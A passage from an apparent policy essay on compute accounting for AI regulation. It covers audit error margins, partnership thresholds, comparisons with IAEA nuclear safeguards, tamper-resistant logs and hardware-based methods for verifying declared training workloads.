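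How much a 6% error would matter also depends on the purpose. Larsen and Dean discuss a cap of 15% on capabilities work. If the error is 6% of all compute, a company that reports 15% might be using 21%, which is well over the cap but far below the 66% in the example. That might be acceptable if the goal is to slow development.

This is less reassuring for tracing, because an audit could meet its target and still miss a run above every threshold discussed so far. At the hypothetical run's speed, 6% of a 200,000-chip fleet could perform 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a quarter, and 6% of a million chips could perform 1.9 × 10^26.

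A company could test fairly cheaply whether 6% is realistic. A small team would run harmless jobs and try to keep them out of the accounts, without telling the auditor when or where. A few dozen attempts would give a better estimate of how much an auditor misses. The team would have to be skilled and well motivated, or the test would overstate how much the auditor catches.

### One developer or several

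A balance also needs a boundary, and the IAEA draws one around each accounting area. Material removed from one area should appear as a receipt in another. A company could likewise record chip-hours it rents to others as removals, and the customer would record them as receipts. Bills from compute providers could confirm both entries.

Partnerships make this harder. Suppose two companies develop a model together, each contributing 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Neither has passed 10^25, but the model took 1.2 × 10^25. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) set out seven principles for rules on how developers count compute. They would treat legal entities in a formal partnership as a single developer, so the two companies would have to report the full 1.2 × 10^25.

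The principle would also close the gap in the EU's rules on modified models. If the affiliate in the invented example had a formal partnership with the original developer, Casper and colleagues would count their compute together, even though the affiliate's own training falls below the one-third limit. Companies that cooperate without a formal agreement are harder to handle, and an authority would probably have to look at which ones share weights, staff or chips.

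Casper and colleagues also want reports to list compute separately for each activity, such as pre-training, later training and synthetic data. Authorities with different definitions could then use the same report. The EU could count the synthetic data, for example, while another jurisdiction left it out, and neither would have to ask the developer to recalculate anything.

Their principles are meant to be hard to game, to work the same way across companies and countries, and to avoid discouraging work that reduces risk. If safety testing counted towards a threshold, for instance, a developer just below it would have a reason to test less. A balance of all chip-hours can avoid this problem by recording safety work in full without adding it to the training total.

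### Past chip-hours leave only records

The comparison with nuclear material fails when an inspector doubts an earlier figure. The main isotope of plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so an inspector who distrusts last year's figure can weigh the plutonium again. Material that has been removed can also leave traces. In 2003 the IAEA found particles of enriched uranium at a workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had recently renovated it.

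An hour of chip time can't be inspected after it has passed. A chip that trained a secret model last Tuesday looks the same as one that was switched off all day. The only remaining evidence is the job logs, the electricity and network records, and whatever the job produced. A hidden training run would produce a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 400 billion parameters takes up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single drive.

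The evidence therefore has to exist before anyone has a reason to doubt the company, and the company mustn't be able to rewrite it. The company could simply send the authority a hash of each day's logs, as with a sealed training plan, though this wouldn't reveal entries that were false from the start.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) goes further by proposing to record fingerprints of the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that the operator could show an outside verifier that no undeclared workload had run there. The verifier would check that the operator couldn't have tampered with this evidence and that the operator's claims were consistent with it. The method is meant to supply raw evidence of how the operator used the cluster, not to determine whether a declared workload was allowed.

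Electrical measurements might provide another record. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies whether the current flowing to a chip can confirm what the operator says the chip is doing. The test compares measurements with reference data, and the paper considers what happens if that data is incomplete or corrupt, which matters because a company with something to hide might supply it. The paper also examines how often the monitor raises false alarms and whether its readings stay stable over time, which an inspector would need to know.

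Opinions differ on how much of this authorities could use now. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things authorities could verify today or in the near future. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a blogger who says he isn't an expert, writes that the technical tools for verifying a treaty aren't ready to deploy. These views are closer than they sound, because authorities can already count chips and multiply by hours, or read a cooperative company's logs, but can't yet prove what the chips did when a company or country wants to cheat.

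*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that even accurate totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and serving users, reveal too little about whether a country is secretly developing AI, and that a verifier needs evidence about individual workloads. This is a fair criticism of the compute balance on its own, although the essay is about hostile nations. A regulator dealing with a domestic company can also interview staff, seize documents and protect whistleblowers, so it can start with rougher measurements.

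Inspectors may be able to recheck declared runs, much as they can reweigh plutonium. Developers save copies of a model during training. If a developer kept these copies along with the data and code, an inspector could rerun a short stretch of training from one copy on trusted machines and check that the result roughly matched the next copy. The match wouldn't be exact because training involves some randomness, so somebody would have to decide how large a difference to accept. Inspectors couldn't do this for the 2.2 million unexplained hours, because they would have no declared run to repeat.
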